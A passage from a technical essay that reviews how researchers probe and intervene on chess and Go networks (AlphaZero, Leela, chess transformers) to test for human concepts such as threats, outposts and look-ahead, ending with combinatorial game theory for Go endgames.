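An $r^2$ of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, so the probe's typical error is half the standard deviation of the labels. If Stockfish's scores had a standard deviation of two pawns, the probe would typically be wrong by one pawn. Stockfish's total score, like AlphaZero's value, evaluates the whole position. Two competent evaluations of the same position should largely agree, so a probe could predict the total fairly well even if AlphaZero did not represent king safety or mobility separately.

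The specific concepts are more informative. One of the rules McGrath and colleagues wrote detects whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, and probes for this threat became more accurate all the way through the network. The label follows from the rules of chess, so an expert could add nothing to it. The threat is hard to detect with a weighted sum of the raw board inputs, so AlphaZero's network apparently computes at least one move ahead before any search.

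For Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance terms, $r^2$ peaked in an early layer of the trained network and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information in further calculations and then discards it, or that it re-encodes it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A researcher who examined only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the network never computed threats.

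A few concepts had scores near zero at every layer. Others, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, could not be decoded well at any layer. Most of these concerned pawns, and the penalty on the probe's weights may partly explain this. Suppose that a network marks a capturable queen by a high activation on the queen's square. A probe needs a weight for each of the 64 squares to detect the queen wherever it stands, but the penalty may leave weights for only the few squares where queens are most often captured. Pawns are more numerous than any other type of piece, so concepts that involve them may need even more weights.

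The labels are another source of error. Stockfish's threats term combines the fact of which pieces are under attack with a judgement about how much each attack matters. A low $r^2$ could mean that AlphaZero doesn't detect the attacks, or that it detects them but weighs them differently. If it weighs them better than Stockfish 8 does, the improvement lowers $r^2$. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that using Stockfish 8 as ground truth is arbitrary, since other engines and versions would give different labels, and that its assessment isn't equivalent to any individual grandmaster's. Their largest errors in predicting the total score followed a pattern, which suggests that some of them reflect real differences between the engines.

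### The same labels in a commentary program

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, used Stockfish 8's terms to generate commentary. They scored 200,000 positions on each term, labelled the top 5% as positive and the bottom 5% as negative, and discarded the rest. They then trained a linear classifier for each term on the activations of a Leela network, at the last layer before the policy and value heads. The classifiers averaged 91% accuracy. Those for threats reached 93% for each side and those for king safety about 95%, while those for bishops and for White's queens were around 75%.

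These figures look much better than AlphaZero's, especially for threats, but Kim and colleagues set an easier test by leaving out the middle 90% of positions. High accuracy on the remaining extremes is compatible with a rather weak representation of the concept. If a probe's outputs and Stockfish's scores both followed a bell curve, a probe with an $r^2$ of only 0.3 over all positions would still classify about 91% of the extremes correctly. The same probe would be right about 68% of the time when deciding whether an ordinary position was above or below the median.

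Kim and colleagues also do not report a probe trained on the raw board. The probes for space and for Black's and White's mobility all scored between 98% and 100%, but mobility, at least, tends to fall as pieces leave the board, so a probe could distinguish very high from very low mobility fairly well by counting pieces.

To comment on a move, the program compares the concept scores before and after it. It then gives GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, the engine's evaluation and the concepts that changed most. Five club-level players rated the comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, correctness was 0.43 with the engine's evaluation alone and 0.60 with the concepts added. The original human comments scored 0.62.

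The concepts made the comments more accurate about parts of a position, but no better at evaluating the whole. Raters found mistakes about immediate tactics in 40% of the comments written without concepts and in 26% of those written with them. References to illegal moves or missing pieces fell from 28% to 20%, though this may be partly because the program also gave the language model a list of the attacks on the board. Misjudgements of long-term advantage rose from 26% to 28%, and wrong evaluations of the move or position from 30% to 34%. Kim and colleagues put both increases within the margin of error.

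Kim and colleagues concede that running Stockfish's code directly would give more accurate concept scores. They prefer probes because a probe on a strong network might capture knowledge that the code lacks, and might help explain the network's mistakes. Both are possible, but when a probe disagrees with the code it was trained to imitate, the cause could be better knowledge in the network or an error in the probe, and someone still has to find out which.

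### Positions chosen by theme

The best-known collection of themed positions is the Strategic Test Suite, which Dann Corbit and Swaminathan Natarajan began in about 2008 to help programmers test their engines. It has 1,500 positions, 100 for each of 15 themes such as "Knight Outposts" and "Center Control", according to jomega's *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*. An outpost is a square deep in enemy territory where a piece is hard to dislodge. Each position has a best move and usually some alternatives that earn partial credit.

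Engines had a large part in choosing these positions, which researchers describe as expert-chosen. Natarajan, posting as swami in *'STS' Test Suite*, reported that he took the first set mostly from games played by Rybka, then the leading engine. He kept a position only if Rybka rated the best move more than 0.2 pawns above the second best. According to rebel13.nl, the strongest engines of the time determined the points for the four best moves. When jomega gave Stockfish 14 three seconds a position, it chose a different move from the listed best move in 220 of the 1,500 positions.

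The themes are also narrower than their names suggest. Swaminathan (2010), in *STS (v12.0)*, defines "Center Control" as placing a piece in the centre and specifies "No pawn moves." The label therefore describes the best move. A position in which White already dominates the centre but should attack on the wing wouldn't qualify, although a commentator would say that White controls the centre. Some labels may not even describe the move well. In *'STS' Test Suite (v2.0)*, Blass quotes a forum member who thought that much of the set on open files was really tactical.

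Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, used six of the themes to probe a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. They also collected 240 positions, 40 for each theme, from high-level games of Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start so that memorised openings are useless. Players rated above 2200 annotated the positions.

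The researchers fitted several probes to activations from layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. One, the concept vector, is a sparse set of weights fitted to score every position with the theme higher than every position without it. Another is ordinary logistic regression. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent after training on standard positions and testing on either standard or Chess960 positions.

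| Theme | Concept vector, standard | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic, standard | Logistic, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing a/b/c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Advancing f/g/h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Center control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
| Pawn play in the center | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |
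| Average | 82.1 | 73.9 | 76.5 | 69.3 |

Accuracy also fell with depth, from roughly 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% at layer 15. Chance appears to be 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers, which produce its strong play, "drift toward alien representations". If they are right, human concepts would be least useful in the layers where a network forms its evaluation.

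### What the probes read

This conclusion depends on what the model outputs, which Lomasov and colleagues describe as move probabilities. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained several versions of the model on positions from 10 million human games for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). The version that outputs move probabilities takes 78 tokens, or units of input, but Lomasov and colleagues report 79. That matches the version that takes a position and one candidate move, then predicts Stockfish 16's estimate of the win percentage after that move as a set of probabilities for 128 ranges. To play, the program evaluates every legal move and picks the best. The model is therefore closer to a value network than to a policy network, which makes the study more relevant to evaluation than its own description suggests.

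It also means the input contained the move. The diagram in the published version of the paper by Lomasov and colleagues shows the best move appended to the board, and the concept vector and the logistic probe use only the activations at that final token. Since the themes describe kinds of best move, the answer may have been largely in the input. For example, only a knight can move from c3 to d5, so the move's name identifies the piece, and a move from g2 to g4 is usually a pawn advance. A probe on an early layer could score well by recognising the move, with little information about the rest of the board.

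This would also explain the fall with depth. Near the output, the activations at the final token have to give a win percentage. A knight move and a pawn move that both lead to a 60% chance of winning need the same prediction, so the last layers don't need to distinguish the moves at that token. Layer 15 is very close to the output, because Ruoss and colleagues' largest model has 16 layers, not the 18 that Lomasov and colleagues report.

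Researchers could test this explanation by keeping each position, appending a different legal move, and running the same probe. If its accuracy fell to about 50%, the probe had been relying on the move. They could also probe the tokens for the board's squares, where a representation of an outpost might remain after it had disappeared from the final token.

### Other explanations for the fall

AlphaZero provides the best evidence against a general drift away from human concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for the Strategic Test Suite's themes in AlphaZero's last shared layer and in its policy and value heads. They fitted concept vectors and measured how often a position with the theme scored higher than one without it. This happened 92% of the time in the last shared layer and in two layers of the value head, one of which has only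 64 activations, and 90% of the time in the policy head. AlphaZero's network evaluates a position without receiving a candidate move, so these probes couldn't have read the move from the input.

The probes could still have used something other than the theme, such as the stage of the game, and Schut and colleagues don't report how well probes predict the themes from the raw board. Probes for Stockfish's terms scored lower in the same layers, at 73% to 77%. Probes could decode the themes about as well from AlphaZero's value head as from the layer before it.

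Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined a Leela policy network by passing each layer's activations directly to its output head. In a tournament between players that each used one layer's preferred moves, ratings rose from 1082 at layer 10 to 2268 for the full network. By this measure, deep layers add most of the playing strength. Sandmann and colleagues could still describe the change in human terms, since the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones.

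The probes may also have had too few examples. Each theme had 100 positions, a fifth of them held out for testing, so each probe had about 80 positive examples for fitting weights on 1,024 activations. A probe can nearly always separate so few points in so many dimensions perfectly, even with random labels, and may still do badly on new positions. A theme that accounts for little of the activity in a deep layer would be the hardest to find.

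Lomasov and colleagues' third probe, a small neural network, suggests that fitting was a problem. It received the activations of all 79 tokens, including the final one, so with suitable weights it could nearly reproduce the logistic probe. It still did worse than that probe, scoring only 57% to 67% on standard positions, and a lack of information can't explain the difference. Schut and colleagues, however, often needed only about ten examples to find a concept such as the presence of a particular piece, and they report similar results for the themes. A small sample therefore isn't always a problem, but its effect on this transformer is unknown.

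The negative examples are also uncertain, because each position in the suite has only one theme label and may contain other themes. If the negatives came from other themes, as seems likely, a position labelled "Knight Outposts" could count as a negative for open files even though it has an important open file. Lomasov and colleagues tried to limit this by leaving out overlapping themes. As with Go comments, random labelling errors would lower the scores at all layers without changing their order, so they can't explain the fall in scores at deeper layers. They could explain part of the difference between the two collections, because different people labelled them.

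### The Chess960 result

Accuracy probably does fall on Chess960, but by less than the "10–20%" that Lomasov and colleagues report. Across six themes and three probes, it fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. A test with 40 positive and 40 negative positions has a standard error of about five points, so the fall for any single theme could easily be due to chance, but accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons.

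Memorised openings are an unlikely cause. The Strategic Test Suite consists of middlegame and endgame positions, where little opening theory applies. Ruoss and colleagues' model also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzles began from a board in its training data, so it can't have done this by recalling the boards. It may still have used a looser form of memorisation, in which it recognises familiar arrangements of pieces.

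Unfamiliar positions are a likelier cause, because they affect both the model and the probes. Lomasov and colleagues say that the model plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level. If it selects the wrong move in a position that experts chose for its knight outpost, the final token may contain a move unrelated to knights. "Knight Outposts" did fall the most for both the concept vector and the logistic probe.

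The probes' training data also mattered. When Lomasov and colleagues trained and tested them on a mixture of standard and Chess960 positions, the concept vectors averaged 82.8%, compared with 82.1% on standard positions alone. The mixture presumably contained 100 standard positions for every 40 from Chess960. If accuracy on the standard positions didn't change, accuracy on the Chess960 positions must have been about 84%, up from 73.9% for probes trained only on standard positions. The same calculation for logistic regression gives about 73%, up from 69.3%. These are estimates, because the paper doesn't report separate scores for the mixture. They suggest that much of the information about the themes was present in Chess960 positions, and that probes fitted to standard chess had missed it.

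*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), from another group, takes the opposite view, that such models can combine what they have learned in new situations. It trains a transformer with Ruoss and colleagues' method and tests it on unusual puzzles and full games of Chess960. The tests are of the moves the model plays, so they don't settle whether it represents an outpost the same way in standard chess and Chess960. But weaker probe scores on Chess960 are not enough to show that a model has only memorised patterns.

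### Code, collections and comments compared

A rule can label positions that no expert has seen. A researcher can move a king one square and rerun the code to see how much the king safety score should change, whereas comments rarely come in such matched pairs. Rules also give numbers, which a researcher can compare with the network's value on the same positions. The same rules can be applied at every layer and stage of training. This let McGrath and colleagues date the appearance of a concept to within a few thousand training steps, which would be very difficult with comments that mention a concept only occasionally.

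Collections of expert-chosen positions are useful for concepts that players can recognise but not easily define. A probe for good outposts, for instance, may need only 100 examples and no formula. These collections are less suited to measuring how strongly a value network responds to a concept, because they consist of clear examples and include few borderline positions, where the concept is present but hardly matters.

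Comments can include exceptions that neither method records. A reviewer may write that a king is exposed but in no danger because the queens are off the board. Code with no rule for this exception would still give the king a poor safety score, and an expert collecting examples of unsafe kings would probably leave the position out.

Players' comments may also depend less on engines. Programmers tune an engine's evaluation terms to help it win, and the Strategic Test Suite's positions were chosen with help from the engine Rybka, so a network's agreement with either set of labels is partly agreement between engines. Reviewers for the Go Teaching Ladder, which closed in 2016, wrote almost all their comments without a superhuman engine to consult.

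## Tests of whether an engine uses what a probe finds

An engine's input lists where every piece stands, and its network carries much of that information from layer to layer. A probe can therefore often recover facts that have no effect on the evaluation, whether the probe's labels come from comments, code or collected positions.

A toy network with two activations is enough to reproduce the earlier example of the exposed king, in which an intervention on the probe's direction left the value unchanged. Let $h_1$ measure how exposed White's king is and $h_2$ White's lead in material, and let the value head calculate White's chances from $h_2$ alone. A probe that reads $h_1$ detects exposed kings perfectly. More generally, if the value depends on a weighted sum $u\cdot h$ and the probe's weights are $w$, shifting the activations by $\delta w$ changes that sum by

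$$u\cdot(h+\delta w)-u\cdot h=\delta\,(u\cdot w)$$

In the toy network $u=(0,1)$ and $w=(1,0)$, so $u\cdot w=0$ and the value stays the same however large the shift.

An intervention like this can also suggest that a network uses a concept when it doesn't. Suppose that $h_1$ is a noisy measure and that players with exposed kings have usually lost material too. The best-fitting probe will then put some weight on material, for instance $w=(1,-0.3)$. Shifting the activations toward a safer king raises $h_2$ as well, and White's estimated chances go up just as they would if the value head used king safety. An intervention can also miss a concept that the network does use, because many networks hold the same information in several places and changing one copy may have little effect.

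### Removing a concept from training

One way to avoid these problems is to train a network without any positions that contain the concept. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, did this with the network of Stockfish 15.1, which has no policy output, so their results concern only value. They trained one version on a full set of positions generated by Leela, and six more on the same set without the positions that contained a chosen concept. Each exclusion removed less than 14% of the data. Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against the full one, 3,000 at each of three search depths.

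| Concept | Positions left out | Score against full version (%) | Elo loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | only one side has a queen | 45.5 | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair | only one side has two bishops | 46.9 | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair | only one side has two rooks | 48.3 | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair | only one side has two knights | 48.6 | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | each side has one bishop, on different colours | 49.0 | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
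| Five dark-square pawns | exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7 | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson used human judgement to choose six concepts. They took five from chess literature, which values a pair of bishops much more than a pair of knights, and invented the sixth to be irrelevant. They then used games to measure how much each concept mattered, and the results largely agreed with the literature.

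Probe accuracy was a poorer guide. Pálsson and Björnsson fitted probes to the activations after the network's second layer, using a million positions from online games. The probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although leaving out the bishop pair lowered Elo about twice as much as leaving out the knight pair. Across the six concepts, linear probe accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with Elo loss. In his thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson calls the relationship only moderate.

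They got a better match by also probing each restricted network and measuring how far accuracy fell. With a small neural network as the probe, the fall correlated at 0.92 with the Elo loss. Accuracy dropped noticeably for the queen advantage and the bishop pair, but hardly at all for the less important concepts. So a probe could detect a knight-pair advantage about equally well in a network that had never trained on one. Subtracting the accuracy of a probe on an untrained network, a standard control, did not improve the match (the correlation was 0.64 for the linear probe).

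Six concepts are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.28 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.69, and about 0.43 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.92. The 0.92 is also the highest of the nine correlations in the study. The method that produced it requires a retrained network, which a researcher could test directly in a match.

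The Elo losses also measure how much weaker a network plays when it hasn't trained on certain positions, which is slightly different from whether it uses a concept, because those positions have other things in common. Pálsson and Björnsson checked for side effects by fitting the evaluations with a weighted sum of the differences in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The network trained without queen advantages valued a queen at about half a pawn less than the full version did. The network trained without the bishop pair undervalued the second bishop, as expected, but the one trained without the knight pair overvalued the second knight, apparently because it applied what it had learned elsewhere to positions where it didn't hold. The experiment therefore shows that training on a concept improves the evaluation, but it can't establish that the original network uses the direction a probe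 finds.

### Concepts that a linear probe misses

Pálsson and Björnsson also tested whether a low score from a linear probe means that the information is absent. They trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. Each input was a chess position written as 768 zeros and ones, one for each combination of square, piece type and colour, and the narrow layer had only 32 activations. The autoencoder rebuilt positions with 99.7% accuracy.

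They then probed for two simple facts, whether White has a queen and whether that queen is on its starting square. Any information in the rebuilt position must have passed through the narrow layer. But during training, the linear probe's accuracy in that layer fell, while its accuracy on the rebuilt position kept rising or stayed at 100%. A small neural network used as a probe detected the information in the narrow layer more reliably.

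Linear probes are usually preferred because a more powerful probe might compute the concept by itself, but a linear probe can miss a concept that later layers can easily use. Neither type of probe therefore shows whether the network uses a concept. The risk of missing a concept matters for Stockfish, whose small network probably has to compress what it represents.

### Testing the concept in play

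Behavioural tests examine an engine's moves, rather than its activations, in positions where knowing a concept should change the choice. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined such tests with probes to study an AlphaZero-style agent that plays Hex on a 9×9 board. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain.

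Researchers tested a Hex-playing agent on nine concepts from guides written for Hex players. In a "bridge", for example, two stones have two empty cells between them, and if the opponent fills one, the owner connects the stones by filling the other. For each concept, the researchers generated 100 boards on which the agent would win if it answered correctly and lose if it didn't. By the end of training, the agent could win on the boards for every concept that helps a player connect.

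The agent did less well with concepts that identify pointless moves. A dead cell cannot affect the result whichever player fills it, and a captured cell is one that a player can make dead. Probes could decode both concepts from the network, though less well than the others. The fully trained agent still filled such cells in 25% of the tests.

The agent may fill dead cells without misunderstanding them, because training rewards winning and a player whose win is already safe loses nothing by wasting a move. Lovering and colleagues describe the agent as sometimes either blind or indifferent. Their tests cover moves chosen by the policy network or by search, and a value network might treat dead cells correctly even when the agent fills them. An easy check would be to swap a black stone in one dead cell with a white stone in another. The swap can't change the winner, so the value should stay the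 same.

A general habit of blocking could also explain some of the successes, because in every winning test the agent had to stop an opponent who was about to connect. Lovering and colleagues did not test whether failing to represent a concept on a particular board leads to a mistake on that board. They found that play began to improve before the probes did. Search seems to have discovered the concepts first, and the network learned them later by imitating the search results. An engine can therefore play in accordance with a concept that its network does not yet represent.

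### Patching ladders and look-ahead

Activation patching is a more direct test. Researchers run a network on two positions that differ in one important respect, copy some activations from one run into the other, and then compute the remaining layers. If the output changes, the copied activations contained information that the network uses.

Ladders in Go suit this method because a single distant stone can decide whether the chase succeeds. Researchers tried it on Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, with 50 pairs of artificial boards. In each pair, one board had a stone in the ladder's path that would save the fleeing group. The policy network typically gave the attacker's next ladder move a probability of 39.7% without this stone and 3.4% with it. The network has 40 blocks of layers, each with 256 channels, or maps of the board. Copying one channel in the first five blocks closed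 79.9% of the gap in log probability, equivalent to a fall from about 40% to 6%. The next most influential channel closed 15.7%.

This channel seems to register a stone along a certain diagonal path. When the researchers moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the channel's activations hardly changed, although the policy changed completely. Other parts of the network must therefore determine whether there is a ladder for the stone to break. Human knowledge supplied the boards and the concept, but the patching showed that "ladder detector", the name a Go player would probably give this channel, is too specific. The results cover only the policy and ladders running in one direction, so they don't explain why Go engines sometimes misread ladders in games.

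In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used patching to test whether Leela's chess network considers future moves without search. This network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a much weaker network doesn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. For each puzzle they also made a slightly altered board on which the strong network no longer preferred the correct move, while the weak network's output barely changed. They did this to try to exclude differences that a simple rule of thumb would detect.

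If the network looks ahead, activations on h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6, and they did. Patching the square of the player's second move in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the largest effect among the other squares averaged 0.55. Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carries information from the later move's square to the earlier one. Setting a single number in this head to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the square of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

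Jenner and colleagues repeated the patching and ablation tests with the network's value (its estimated chance of winning) in place of the move's probability, and found similar effects. Disabling the same head lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 38%. Another head, in the last layer, mattered more to the value than to the policy.

Human judgement played only a small part. The correct moves came from computer-generated puzzles, and the researchers contributed the idea of where to look. All the puzzles have one clearly best line, and most involve a sacrifice. The effects are weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. The study shows that Leela looks ahead in sharp tactical positions, but it is less relevant to features such as outposts and pawn structure, which players discuss most in quiet positions.

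### Correct moves that later layers override

Even when a network uses a computation, other factors may outweigh it. Sandmann and colleagues examined the same Leela network layer by layer and found many puzzles where a middle layer favours the correct move but the final output doesn't. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. Patching, ablation and probing gave much the same evidence of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles as in the solved ones, though the effects were somewhat smaller.

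The correct move was a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the late layers' preference for safe moves was responsible by changing the activations to counteract it, using concepts such as king safety and threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The labels came from concepts that players would recognise, and changing the network's preference for those concepts changed its moves in the expected direction.

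All of this applies to the policy. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the chosen move. The value head has a slight advantage in this comparison because it evaluates boards where the first move has already been played. Still, a researcher who studied only the policy might have concluded that Leela underrates sacrifices, even though its value head nearly always ranked these two moves correctly.

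### Features that people name afterwards

The tests described so far begin with a concept and look for it in the network. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, instead found features in BT4, a newer Leela network, and then named them. They approximated the network's layers with large sets of features, of which only 30 at a time are active on any square in each component. This approximation is imperfect, but it captures more than 60% of the variance in every component. To name a feature, they looked at the boards and squares where it was most active.

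To check the names, they selected some features and wrote a rule for each. Precision is how often the rule holds when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the rule holds.

| Feature, as Lin and colleagues interpret it | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100 | 100 |
| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0 | 86.6 |
| Exchange of queens | 74.6 | 49.5 |
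| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate | 67.0 | 10.0 |
| Square where the player's queen or rook can give check or mate | 64.5 | 75.2 |
| High value (above 0.8) | 89.9 | 41.6 |
| Low value (below −0.8) | 83.1 | 77.7 |

Features for simple facts about pieces match their rules best, while those for tactical ideas match less well. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to features being narrower than their names suggest. If so, the feature for mate threats responds to a particular kind of threat that can't be identified from its name.

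The features for high and low value are the closest this study comes to evaluation. Both are in the last layer, which also feeds the value head, so their presence there is unsurprising. They respond to positions that the network itself evaluates as very good or very bad for the player to move. They don't divide the value into parts such as king safety or material, and the rules compare them with the network's own output, not with a player's opinion. In their interventions, Lin and colleagues measured changes in move probabilities.

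Three chess players, with ratings above 2100, 2000 and 1000, judged the features without knowing their type. They scored how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of pattern, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.15 for one type of feature and 3.73 for the other, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons. The scores show that people can recognise patterns in the features, but the players did not judge how much a pattern should affect the choice of move. Their opinions on this would have been of limited use, because BT4 had beaten the strongest of them 5–0 without using search.

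In the main example, White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture with check. Such failures are rare, and the network solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles. Checkmate wins the game under the rules of chess, so no expert is needed to judge which move is better.

Some of the interventions fit the features' names well. A feature that marks squares defended by the opponent's rook was correctly inactive on h7, because the rook doesn't protect the pawn there. When Lin and colleagues activated the feature on that square, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. The network also gave the mating move a lower probability because of White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Taking this pawn off the board raised the move's probability to 91.7%, and removing only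 the feature that registers the pawn raised it to 90.6%.

Lin and colleagues explain this by arguing that the network overrates the defence the pawn provides. With the pawn on g2, they say, it treats White's queen as protected and the position as stable, and so becomes too cautious. The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence that the pawn matters. Removing the pawn's feature also weakened a feature for queen exchanges, which they take to mean that the queen now seemed unprotected. But suppressing the queen-exchange feature directly raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 of the roughly 62 percentage points that needed explaining. The pawn probably affects the decision mostly in other ways, though "too cautious" remains a plausible human description of the result.

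*Chessformer* includes a similar search for features. Monroe and colleagues examined Maia-3, a network trained to predict human players' moves, and labelled the first 20 features from each layer themselves. Many of these features respond to forks and pins, and are most active on the squares involved. In their Leela network, they also found an attention head whose pattern covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game but mainly king moves late in it, which fits the common advice to use the king actively in the endgame. They call these findings preliminary. They did not test the effect of changing the features, so it is unknown whether the policy or the value depends on them.

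Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, did run interventions on Maia-3, though only for its policy. The network takes players' ratings as an input, so the same weights can imitate a beginner or an expert. Litman wrote code to find forks of king and queen, disabled each of the 128 attention heads in turn, and recorded how much the score of the forking move changed. He summarised the results by the average depth of the heads that mattered,

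$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total change caused by the heads in layer $\ell$. For knight forks, raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average 0.88 layers deeper in a network of eight layers. One head in an early layer had about the same effect at every rating. Two deeper heads became four to eight times as influential, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect. If Litman had tested the network only at 700, he could easily have taken the early head for the main fork detector and overlooked the other two.

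## Whether local judgements add up to a whole evaluation

Probes and interventions usually deal with one concept at a time, but the value is one number for the whole board. Whether an expert's correct descriptions of every part of a position would determine its value depends on how much the parts affect each other. In some late Go endgames the parts don't affect each other, so a precise enough description of each part determines the result.

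### Endgames that split into regions

Towards the end of a Go game, stones that the opponent can no longer capture often wall off the remaining areas from one another. A move in one area then can't change the score in another. The players still take turns on the whole board, so a player who moves in one area gives up the chance to move somewhere else that turn. In combinatorial game theory, such a position is a sum of games. Wolfe and Berlekamp applied the theory to Go in *Mathematical Go* (1994) and solved endgame problems that had stumped professional players.

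Müller and Gasser (1996), in *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames*, built the theory into a program. It finds the stones that are certain to survive, separates the regions between them, works through the possible sequences of moves in each region, and combines the results. Some sequences have one player moving several times in a row, because the opponent may be playing elsewhere. The program plays one class of endgames perfectly, so it could also reliably check judgements about them.

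The notation $\{a\mid b\}$ describes a region that is worth $a$ points to Black if Black moves there first and $b$ points if White does. A negative number means points for White. In one of Müller and Gasser's positions, Black has six points of safe territory and White has four, so Black starts with a lead of 2. Two of the unsettled regions are $\{1\mid 0\}$ and $\{0\mid -2\}$. If these were the only two left and Black moved first, he should play in $\{0\mid -2\}$, where the difference between the two values is larger. White would then play in the other, and Black would win by 2 + 0 + 0 = 2. If White moved first, White would take two points in $\{0\mid -2\}$, Black would take one point in $\{1\mid 0\}$, and Black would win by 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

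When every region has a single move left, a formula gives the result directly. Let $m_i=(a_i+b_i)/2$ be the average value of region $i$ and $x_i=(a_i-b_i)/2$ the amount that the first move there gains compared with the average. Number the regions so that $x_1\ge x_2\ge x_3\dots$, and let $c$ be Black's lead in safe territory. Then

$$\text{Black's lead} = c+\sum_i m_i \pm (x_1-x_2+x_3-\dots)$$

with a plus sign if Black moves first and a minus sign if White does. In the example the averages are 0.5 and −1 and the gains are 1 and 0.5, which gives 1.5 ± 0.5.

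Most real regions contain follow-up moves, which make local judgements far harder to combine. Wolfe (2002) proved in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* that finding the winner of a sum of simple, completely separate regions is at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time. So even when complete and correct descriptions of every region determine the result, calculating it may be impractical.

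### Why "White is better here" is too coarse to add

A reviewer could fairly say that White is better in the region $\{0\mid -2\}$ and that Black is better in $\{1\mid 0\}$. Both remarks would also be true if the first region were $\{0\mid -6\}$. Black would still win by 2 if he moved first, but he would lose by 3 if White did. The remarks therefore don't distinguish a won game from one that depends on whose turn it is.

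More precise labels don't solve the problem. Combinatorial game theory sorts games into four classes: Black wins whoever starts, White wins whoever starts, the first player wins, or the first player loses. *Finding Golden Nuggets by Reduction* (2015) notes that knowing the classes of two games is not enough to determine the class of their sum. In each row of the table below, both regions have the same correct label, "whoever moves first here comes out ahead".

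| Two regions | Black's lead if Black starts | Black's lead if White starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{3\mid -1\}$ and $\{3\mid -1\}$ | 2 | 2 | Black wins |
| $\{1\mid -3\}$ and $\{1\mid -3\}$ | −2 | −2 | White wins |
| $\{4\mid -4\}$ and $\{1\mid -1\}$ | 3 | −3 | whoever starts wins |
| $\{2\mid -2\}$ and $\{2\mid -2\}$ | 0 | 0 | level |

Before a local label can be added to others, it needs two numbers, one for when Black moves first and one for when White does. It needs more if there are follow-up moves. A single number, such as "worth about a point to Black", gives the average but not the gain from moving first.

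Even exact values for the parts of a game must be combined by the right rule. In games such as Nim, where both players always have the same moves available, each part has a whole number called its Grundy number. *Ordinal Sums with Substitution of Impartial Games* (2026) gives the rule for combining these numbers, which is binary addition without carrying. Parts with Grundy numbers 3 and 5 combine to 6, and two parts with Grundy number 5 combine to 0, which means the player to move loses.

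### What breaks independence

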